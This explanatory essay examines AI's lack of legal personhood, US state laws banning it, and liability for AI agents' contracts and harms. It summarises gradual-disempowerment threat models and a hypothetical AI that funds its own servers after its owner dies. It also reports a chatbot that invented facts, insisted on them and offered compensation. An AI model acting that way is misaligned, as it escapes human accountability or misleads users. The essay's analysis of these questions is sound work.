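# Legal Non-Personhood of AI and the Requirement of a Human Principal as Safeguards of Human Control

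## Why might AI's lack of legal personhood keep humans in charge?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties that courts will enforce. Human beings, companies, charities and many public bodies have it, but AI systems do not. A program cannot own a bank balance, take on a lease in its own name or be sued, so a human being, or a body that human beings own, has to do these things instead. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, four American states have written this exclusion into law.

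The question now matters in practice because businesses use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, payments or code. Some politicians and writers regard AI's lack of legal personhood as a safeguard. They reason that if only humans can own things and make binding deals, humans will stay in charge of the economy however capable the software becomes. Critics reply that software can steer decisions without owning anything. The dispute depends on a few legal concepts and on a theory of how people could lose influence without anybody seizing it.

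### Persons, companies and agents

A legal person is anyone or anything the law allows to hold rights and duties. A natural person is a human legal person, and a juristic person is a non-human one created by law, such as a company. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that in common-law countries "legal person" sometimes means only a juristic person. The paper also contrasts humans, who are born with fundamental rights that no state may revoke, with companies, which a state creates and may dissolve. In law at least, a government could therefore dissolve a company run by AI.

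Legal theorists often describe personhood as a bundle. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists the usual contents: owning property, entering contracts, acquiring rights and owing obligations, and suing and being sued in one's own name. An owner has a claim to property that a court will protect against other people. Each party to a contract can enforce the other's promise. Being open to lawsuits is as much a part of the bundle as being able to bring them, because it gives an injured party someone to pursue.

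Legal personhood covers different things for different kinds of person. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* distinguishes "thin" from "thick" personhood. Companies and some rivers have the thin kind, which covers little more than owning property, making contracts and suing. Human citizens have the thick kind, which includes political rights such as the vote.

Who or what counts as a legal person has also changed over time. Roman law recognised only the free male citizen as a legal subject and classed slaves as property, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) recounts. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to accommodate the Māori view of the river as an ancestor. Campaigns for animal personhood have had little success. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of ships, which a court can arrest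 and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. Nobody who supports that rule thinks the ship is conscious. These cases make it hard to argue that AI by its nature cannot be a legal person. Legislators and judges decide whether it is one, and they could change the current rule.

The most common juristic person is the company. It owns its assets and owes its debts, while its shareholders own the shares. Shareholders usually have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they put in. Someone who invests $10,000 in a company that later owes an accident victim $1 million loses the $10,000 but keeps their house. The Law Commission notes that English law makes limited liability conditional on the company registering, naming its directors and the "people with significant control" over it, and filing annual accounts. In the United States, many small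 businesses choose a more flexible form, the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out who makes decisions, who gets the profit and what happens when a member leaves.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to let another, the agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's direction, and the agent consents. An estate agent or a company's purchasing officer fits this definition, but an AI agent does not, despite its name, because it is not a legal person and its consent has no legal meaning. The human principal of an AI agent is the human on whose behalf it acts and who is legally responsible for it.

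### A thing that someone uses

American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. English lawyers take much the same view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published a legal statement on unintended harms, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others, and it concludes that existing English law can generally cope. In 2015 the American legal scholar Jack Balkin had reduced the matter to the question of how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause benefits or injuries. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes this passage as representative of an influential school.

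A few governments have considered or announced some form of legal status for AI or robots. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia in October 2017, and a district of Tokyo gave an AI system "residency" the same year. The Law Commission reports that some commentators attributed both to publicity. The European Parliament had asked in February 2017 whether robots needed a new category of legal personality, but a group of experts objected in an open letter, and the idea went no further. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a more concrete proposal, a bill for a "non-human corporation" that could sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that the bill still requires a human who answers for the company's debts.

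### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and government. This is slower than the sudden event that fears about AI usually centre on, in which a system escapes its makers or turns on them. It could happen without any AI system wanting power, if firms, officials and consumers simply keep choosing the cheaper or better option.

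The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it holds, is that institutions cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payment for labour has made up around 60% of it for over a century. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

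States have depended on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and rulers who needed an educated workforce and a willing army had reason to build schools and widen political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. By the same argument, even ideologies could do only limited damage, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

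Suppose AI systems come to do most work more cheaply than people. Households would no longer get most of their money from wages. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less to gain from healthy, educated or contented citizens. An automated security force would fire on a crowd without the hesitation human officers might feel. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to firms that did not, which would push even managers who disliked the trend to reduce supervision. Other institutions could not easily fix these problems. If the state redistributed AI wealth to people who no longer earned, they would come to depend on a state that no longer needed them.

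Disempowerment can be absolute or relative. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure food, land or energy because AI-run activity outbids them. In relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, and live on capital income or public payments, but they play a shrinking part in economic decisions. A relatively disempowered society could look prosperous by every ordinary statistic.

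This is a theoretical argument about a situation that its proponents say has no precedent. Their closest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and so need their citizens less. These governments tend to be less accountable to their people. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. It still taxes its citizens heavily, though, and needs their labour, so it does not show what happens when a government needs neither. The theory also assumes that AI becomes competitive with humans in nearly every role. If people keep an advantage in a large share of work, much of the state's dependence on them survives.

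Kulveit and colleagues say less about law, but their argument gives reason not to rely on it. Statutes secure people's rights because humans write, interpret and enforce them, using discretion at each stage. AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If they come to draft legislation and decide cases too, the rules could grow so complex that people cannot use them without machine help. A rule that only humans may own property would be one of those rules, and it would be only as reliable as the institutions applying it.

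They list "restricting AI ownership of assets" as a possible measure, alongside compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The incentive to get around a limit grows with the money it costs, and a country that enforces it alone may fall behind others.

### From no rights to human control

The case for treating non-personhood as a safeguard can be set out in four steps:

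1. An AI system can hold no legal rights.
2. So every asset it handles and every contract it concludes belongs to a human or to a human-owned body.
3. So some human is answerable for what the system does.
4. So that human keeps control.

Few people explicitly argue for the whole chain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes, defends its beginning. He warns that if AI is granted personhood, "you could have corporations without humans" lobbying politicians and suing people in court with "no human behind". An opinion piece from April 2025, *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood*, raises the same worry in economic terms, warning that AI systems could quietly accumulate property and contracts until humans cannot easily challenge them. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator who backed that state's ban, cares more about the third step. In an email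 that *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reproduces, she listed "individual accountability" and the integrity of human rights among her reasons. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, a critical survey of the state bills, also finds that accountability for harms is among their main motives, along with religious belief and child safety.

The Law Commission gives another, more technical reason. If an AI were a legal person, its developer could use it as a "liability shield", letting the system take the blame while the developer keeps the money. Present law prevents this because only humans and their companies can be held liable.

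The early steps of this argument are persuasive. A system with no legal rights cannot ask a court to return money that its owner has taken back, or to stop its owner from deleting it. It can therefore manage anything only as long as its owner allows it to.

The later steps of the argument are weaker. The second assumes that the AI system has an owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then injures somebody, there is no one to hold responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same gap, which can arise deliberately, when someone sets up an agent to act on its own behalf, or accidentally, when an agent becomes detached from its principal. Non-personhood does not prevent this and only means that the system has no lawful claim to the money it spends.

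The last step has the deeper problem, because AI can gain influence over decisions without gaining any rights. A king's adviser may own nothing and still decide every policy if the king always takes the advice. Arbel and colleagues observe that AI agents already make countless choices that no human "conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that handing over such choices is the purpose of using them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a series of substitutions that are each reasonable and well controlled but together amount to gradual disempowerment.

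There is some direct evidence that people hand over decisions in this way, though it comes from private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They included users who asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, and some who later regretted it. In a separate set of conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for harm.

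The study shows that some people give up decisions to a system with no legal standing, and that they tend to like it. It cannot show how a firm or a ministry will behave, and it measured potential harm more often than actual harm. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic, which makes the product, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Defenders of non-personhood argue that influence without rights lasts only as long as the human allows it. A king can dismiss an adviser more easily than a rival with land and an army. On this view, non-personhood protects human control by keeping delegation reversible. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) accepts that this arrangement may look unproblematic while AI systems are clearly tools, but expects it to become unstable once they pursue their own goals and plan over long periods. The paper favors giving AI some limited legal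 standing instead. The two sides disagree about whether humans will be able, in practice, to take back the decisions they delegate.

### Title, benefit and control

Someone can own a company while exercising little control over it. In a hypothetical case, a woman is the sole shareholder and director of a company that sells bicycle parts online. Three years ago she installed an AI manager, which chooses suppliers, sets prices, makes contracts in the company's name, answers complaints and prepares the accounts for her signature. She receives a dividend every quarter. She has never refused one of the AI's decisions, and she no longer knows who supplies the brake pads.

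Legal title, the ownership that a court will recognise and enforce, is where the safeguard requires it to be. The company owns the stock and the cash, and she owns the company. She also has the benefit, since all the profit goes to her. Effective control, the practical ability to set aims and to refuse or reverse decisions, is separate from both title and benefit.

The owner's inactivity does not show whether she has lost control of the business. If she holds the passwords, can read the records, and could hire a human manager next month at a tolerable cost, she has control and is choosing not to use it. But suppose the records make sense only to the software, supplier terms change hourly, and every competitor runs the same way. She may still lawfully switch the software off, but the business would fail within weeks, so she cannot use that right in practice. The share register would be identical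 in both cases, so it cannot show whether she has control.

Shareholders in large companies have long left decisions to hired managers. But those managers are legal persons who owe duties to the company, and they can lose their careers or be ordered by a court to pay damages. An AI manager owes nothing and can lose nothing in law because it is not a legal person, and the safeguard relies on that same fact. This is why Arbel and colleagues hold that tracing each AI action to a human will not be enough. They propose a company that humans would own and AI systems would run, with a digital certificate linking every act to the company and through it to its owners. The certificate would identify who owns the firm and who might have to pay, but it would not make the owner of the bicycle business look at any contracts.

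If most firms came to resemble hers in its second version, an inspector could find a human owner behind every asset in the economy. The first two steps of the argument would hold everywhere, and the third usually would too. Such an economy would also be a fair example of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve power through a period of rapid technological growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost its power to entrepreneurs.

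## Which laws rule out AI personhood, and what do they change?

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws meant to keep AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho and Utah forbid granting AI personhood, while North Dakota and Tennessee only define the word "person" to exclude AI. Both kinds of law control how courts read the state's own statutes, but a prohibition also limits what judges may do when no statute covers the case.

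### What the four laws provide

Under Idaho's two-sentence law, AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). The law does not define personhood or name the officials it binds. It preserves the status of every municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, added that protection after her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably include human beings and companies. She replaced the draft within a week (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026).

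The cut-off date is odd, because people register new companies every day. The sensible reading is that the date applies to kinds of entity, so a corporation formed tomorrow would still be protected. On that reading, a new type of company that Idaho created after July 2022, such as one for AI-run businesses, would not be protected.

Utah's drafting is more careful. *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) bars any "governmental entity" from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. Liebman notes that "governmental entity" covers courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The legislature defined legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual, or those of a person other than an individual, so the ban covers both the thick personhood of human beings and the thin personhood of companies. Because the definition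 includes obligations as well as rights, a Utah court could neither let an AI system sue nor treat one as a defendant in its own right.

It is less clear whether Utah could give an AI system one or two specific rights. During the committee hearing on the bill, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to keep functioning without making it a person. If he was correct, the ban might also allow a narrow right for AI. The statute does not specify how many rights amount to personhood.

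The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* originally denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to AI, animals, objects, corporations and government bodies, though a separate clause left existing companies unaffected. Legislators replaced this prohibition with a definition of "person" as an individual, an organization or a government body. The enacted definition does not include environmental elements, AI, animals or inanimate objects.

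AI Frontiers counts North Dakota's definition of "person" as a ban on AI personhood, but Liebman does not, because the definition only guides the interpretation of statutes. Liebman's reading fits the text better. The distinction matters little where a North Dakota statute gives a right to a "person", but it could matter where a right comes from judge-made law, which the definition does not govern.

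Sources disagree about which words Tennessee's law redefines. The bill as filed, reproduced in LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), excluded AI from the term "person" and also dealt with "human being", "life" and "natural person". The law firm Orrick still lists all four terms in its tracker of AI laws. The wording matters because a law that excluded AI only from "human being" and "natural person" would not rule out AI becoming a juristic person, as companies are.

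The caption of the enacted version settles most of the doubt. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the law clarifies that a "person" in the Tennessee code does not include AI, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. The other three terms no longer appear. Since "person" in that code includes companies as well as human beings, the exclusion keeps AI out of both kinds of legal personhood. Like North Dakota's law, though, it works by defining a word, and it does not forbid courts to recognise rights that come from outside the code.

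| State | Method | Whom it binds | What else it excludes | Position of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Prohibition | Names nobody | Environmental elements, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | Keeps entities recognised before July 1, 2022 |
| North Dakota (2023) | Definition of "person" | Anyone applying the state code | Environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects | "Organization" counts as a person |
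| Utah (2024) | Prohibition | Courts, legislature, local governments, many agencies | Ten other categories, including land, water, plants and weather | Not on the excluded list |
| Tennessee (2026) | Definition of "person" | Anyone applying the state code | Algorithms, software, hardware, machines | Companies count as persons |

### Why legislators passed them

The early laws were mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers, land and animals. Nichols told an Idaho Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it was concerned that animal personhood would hamper its business. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". The Associated Press report *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, carried by East Idaho News, likewise described the bill's purpose as preventing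 environmental protections in the form of rights.

When Nichols discussed machines in her testimony, she cited a robot brothel that a Canadian company had planned to open in Texas. She claimed that its promoters were about to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman found no evidence that anyone had proposed this, and Houston had blocked the business in any case. Liebman, a professor of animal law, opposes these statutes, but he quotes recordings of the hearings that support his account of the sponsors' priorities. In the Idaho Senate debate, James Patrick explained his support by saying, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

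In North Dakota, Thomsen cited a Californian tribe's 2019 decision to grant rights to the Klamath River in *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361* (2023). The sponsor of Utah's bill, Walt Brooks, said that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon", and much of the opposition at the bill's first hearing came from people who wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Utah's list of things denied personhood includes AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather.

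By 2026 the sponsors were talking about AI itself. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI chief executives, attempts to run chatbots for public office, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. Senator Mark Pody, one of the two sponsors, wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". He came closest to raising the concern that people will lose influence when he said setting the distinction early "ensures innovation serves people, not replaces or redefines them".

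Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, gave a more practical reason. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he wanted to stop a company from blaming its software when, for example, a self-driving car crashes. This is the "liability shield" problem the Law Commission raised. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, who shares the concern but thinks a more immediate problem is that in some states it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The liability rules for the two differ greatly, and none of the four enacted laws settles this question.

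All four laws passed by wide margins. According to Liebman, Idaho's passed 50–17 in the House and 30–5 in the Senate, and Utah's passed 58–11 and 19–6. Votes in both states split mostly along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. The North Dakota House approved the final text 85–5, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023). FastDemocracy lists Tennessee's votes as 93–2 in the House and 26–6 in the Senate.

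### What changed in practice

The laws took no rights away from AI systems, which had none in any of these states beforehand. AI Frontiers concludes that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, since judges in common-law countries can arguably make law as well as apply it. Such recognition is possible in principle, since a 1972 New York ruling quoted by Liebman held that legal personhood was not a question of biology.

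But judges have shown little interest in using that freedom. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an AI system cannot hold the copyright in works it creates because it is not an "author" under the Copyright Act. The court based this result on a federal statute, not a personhood ban, and a state ban could not have changed it. American courts have also rejected every attempt to win personhood for animals, often adding that such a change is a matter for legislatures. So the bans mostly prevent judges from doing something they were already declining to do.

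These limits on judges would matter more if AI systems changed enough to make judges reconsider AI personhood. A Utah judge who became convinced that an AI system should be able to own property would have to wait for the legislature to amend the law. A judge in North Dakota or Tennessee would have slightly more freedom, because a claim based on judge-made law would not depend on the statutory definition.

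Utah's ban has faced one court challenge. In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, filed a *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* arguing, among other things, that the law was vague, unconstitutional and a breach of the separation of powers between legislature and courts. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 without ruling on whether the ban is constitutional, because it did not consider the dispute one that it could properly decide.

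### Companies run by AI

AI Frontiers also claims that the enacted laws do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation. The texts support this, since none of the four mentions directors, managers or how a company makes decisions, and all of them leave companies as legal persons. The omission is most noticeable in Tennessee, where the sponsors had cited AI chief executives as a reason for acting.

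The legal scholar Linda Halsey argued in a 2024 article, summarised by Liebman, that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. The two would conflict if a court decided that recognising such a company meant granting personhood to its software. Idaho's wording gives that interpretation little support, because the company would own the assets and make the contracts, and the clause that protects companies does not depend on who runs them.

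The definitions could still have an indirect effect. Where a state's company law requires a director or manager to be a "person", a statute that defines the word to exclude AI would keep an AI system out of the post. It would not stop a human director from approving whatever the software recommended. Whether a company may continue with no human members depends on each state's company law, not on these definitions.

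### Ohio's longer list of prohibitions

Some newer bills do address whether AI can hold company office. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the most detailed one, *H. B. No. 469*, in the Ohio General Assembly. Its definition of AI is wide enough to include older programs that follow fixed rules and today's language models. An "owner" is any human, company or other recognised entity that creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, so several firms could be owners of the same system.

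The bill would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them any form of legal personhood. It would also rule out particular legal relationships, including marriage. An AI system could not be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system, and any attempted union would be void. Claggett's reasons are religious, and AI Frontiers reports that he has invoked the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God.

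The clause on company office would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company or partnership, or in any similar role, and would void any such appointment. This would stop a board from naming a chatbot as chief executive, but it would have much less effect on the bicycle-parts company from the earlier example, because its owner is the sole director and never appointed the software to anything. A court might still decide that the software "serves as" a manager, but the clause provides no consequence other than voiding an appointment.

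The bill would not recognize AI systems as legal entities that can own, control or hold title to property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever they generated or managed would belong to "the person responsible" for their development, deployment or operation. Those may be three different companies, and the bill does not set an order of priority among them. A company could still give software practical control of its account, letting it move money in and out, because the account would remain the company's.

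The liability clauses would make the owner or user who directed the AI responsible for harm it causes, whether or not that person used it as intended. A developer or manufacturer could be liable for a defect, but not merely because somebody misused the product. The AI system itself could not be liable, and calling it "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse its owner. Owners would also have to maintain "proper oversight" of systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Failing to do so "may constitute negligence", which would normally matter only after somebody had suffered harm and sued. Owners and developers would have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

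The bill also deals with firms that put a risky AI system into a subsidiary with hardly any money. Courts can sometimes set aside limited liability and make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Under the Ohio bill, parent companies and major stakeholders would not be liable in this way unless the claimant proved one of three things:

- that somebody deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages;
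- that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability;
- that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield.

The next subsection bars companies from using corporate law's protections to evade responsibility for harm that AI directly causes. A court would have to decide how to apply the two provisions together.

The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* closely matches the Ohio text in content and wording, including the clauses on marriage, company office, property and liability. However, the Ohio text limits parent companies' liability to three situations, while the Missouri text gives courts the power to hold parent companies liable in those situations. The summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* describes a matching bill. According to AI Frontiers, Wisconsin's AB 959 also declared that AI systems were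 not conscious and would have barred them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

### Where the other bills stand

AI Frontiers found that legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to rule out AI personhood since 2022. On September 1, 2026, it counted only four enacted laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. By that count, Ohio, Oklahoma, Missouri, Wisconsin, South Carolina and Washington had no ban at that date.

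Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill 94–2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Ohio's bill belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of December.

The bills in South Carolina and Washington, and one in Missouri, copy Utah's 11 categories and its definitions. The Washington bill followed a November 2024 vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill's sponsor, Hunter Abell, called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda", so AI was again incidental to a dispute about rivers.

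Kentucky may be the next state to rule out AI personhood. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, was introducing legislation to confirm that AI cannot be a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability. Her proposal departs from the party-line votes in Idaho and Utah, and it concerns the accountability of people who use AI.

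## Who answers when an AI agent makes a contract or causes harm?

Contract law and tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as carelessness, determine who pays when an AI agent breaks a promise or injures somebody. Laws that deny AI personhood do not settle this. Contract law connects the machine to a person almost automatically, while tort law usually requires the injured person to prove something about the company behind the software.

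### Contracts that no human has read

Under American law, a firm that lets software make its deals must honour them. The main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a contract between their users even if no human knew the terms. So if the AI manager of the bicycle-parts company orders brake pads, the company owes the price, even if its owner never heard of the order.

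The Act's drafters also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition when such programs arrived.

The other party to a contract has one more person to claim against when the agent is human. Suppose a purchasing officer signs a deal without authority, and the firm did nothing to suggest she had it. The firm owes nothing, but the supplier can claim compensation from her. Nobody can sue software, so if an AI agent makes such a deal, either its user honours it or the supplier bears the loss.

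The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an action by an automated system counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user could not have expected it. For example, a supplier could not hold the bicycle company to an order for ten million brake pads that plainly resulted from a malfunction.

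Apart from surprises of that kind, the person who chose to use the software owes the money, whether or not anyone read the contract.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose the AI manager switches to a cheaper supplier, the new brake pads fail, and a cyclist breaks a leg. The cyclist could try several kinds of claim.

In negligence, the cyclist must prove that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused an injury. A company that tested its software, capped the software's spending and checked new suppliers may have taken reasonable care. If so, the cyclist loses this claim even though the software chose badly.

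Vicarious liability, an employer's liability for its employees' wrongs, is more generous to victims. The cyclist would need to prove that an employee did something wrongful in the course of the job, such as buying pads without checking them. The employer then pays even if it hired and supervised that employee well. But this claim requires an employee who can commit a legal wrong. Because software is not a legal person, it has no legal duties to breach, so on the usual view it has committed no wrong for which the employer could be liable. A firm that replaces its human buyer with software may therefore become harder to sue. Some scholars want courts to treat AI agents like employees for this purpose, which would close the gap without making the agents legal persons.

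Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, only that the defendant carried on a certain kind of activity, or kept a certain kind of thing, and that it caused the harm. The standard examples are blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Nobody has established that running an AI agent belongs in this category, and using one to buy brake pads almost certainly does not.

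Product liability is the cyclist's best option. The cyclist must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but in many places need not prove that the maker was careless. The pads are obviously a product. A claim against the developer of the AI manager would be harder, because courts disagree about whether software is a product or a service, and the cyclist would have to identify a defect in a system that may have worked as designed.

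### Two chatbots that made false statements

Two rulings show that courts can differ in how they attribute a chatbot's statements to the company that runs it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a traveller could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

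In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

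Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money by doing so. Rivers found all of this proven and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. He held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's words were accurate, and did not treat those words as a contract.

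The Air Canada decision is well known but has limited authority. The airline never explained why it should escape liability for its chatbot, and it did not file the contract terms it relied on. Small-claims decisions of this kind also do not bind other courts. But a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since taken a similar view. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misrepresentations and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

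A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In 2025 a man asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions. Sixth Tone reported that the app invented a campus and continued to say it existed after he objected. The app then said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

The full judgment is not public, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the court's reasoning based on the court's December 2025 announcement. The court held that AI has no "civil subject status" in Chinese law, so the app could not make a binding promise itself. The app was also not an agent, representative or messenger of the company, and nothing suggested that the company had programmed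 it to offer compensation. Because such systems are known to produce unreliable output, the user could not reasonably have taken the promise as the company's.

On the remaining issue, the false information, the court classed the app as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. He could not, because the company had displayed prominent warnings and used the safeguards common in its industry. The court also found that he had suffered no actual harm. It said that apps for healthcare or psychological counselling would have to meet a higher standard.

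Air Canada would also have been liable, as an employer, if a human clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong advice. The chatbot's lack of legal personhood still helped Moffatt in one respect, because the airline had nobody else to blame. If the chatbot had been a legal person and an independent contractor, the airline could have told Moffatt to sue the chatbot instead, which would have had no money to pay damages.

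In the Hangzhou case, AI's lack of legal personhood hurt the claimant's case. Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, summarises the ruling as holding that AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as an agent or representative. On that reasoning, the promise bound neither the software nor the company. The claimant would probably have lost anyway, because a court would have doubted that even a human help-desk worker had authority to offer a stranger 100,000 yuan over a wrong answer. UNCITRAL's article on surprises would lead to the same result.

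Moffatt spent money relying on an ordinary statement about the airline's own fares, whereas the Hangzhou claimant relied on an extraordinary promise and lost nothing. Those differences explain the two outcomes better than the chatbots' legal status, which was the same in both countries.

### Blaming the software

California has gone further than the Canadian tribunal and barred one defense by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This stops a company from using AI as the "liability shield" that worried the Law Commission, even without a ban on AI personhood.

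AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The injured cyclist would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the developer and the bicycle company blamed each other, the court would have to divide responsibility under the ordinary rules.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, classes software, including AI, as a product. The Hangzhou court ruled against the claimant on this question. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely,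 though the defendant can rebut the presumption. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The Directive covers products more broadly than it covers losses. Only human beings can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent had entered could not. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover the fare.

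### Who answered for the intrusions of 2026

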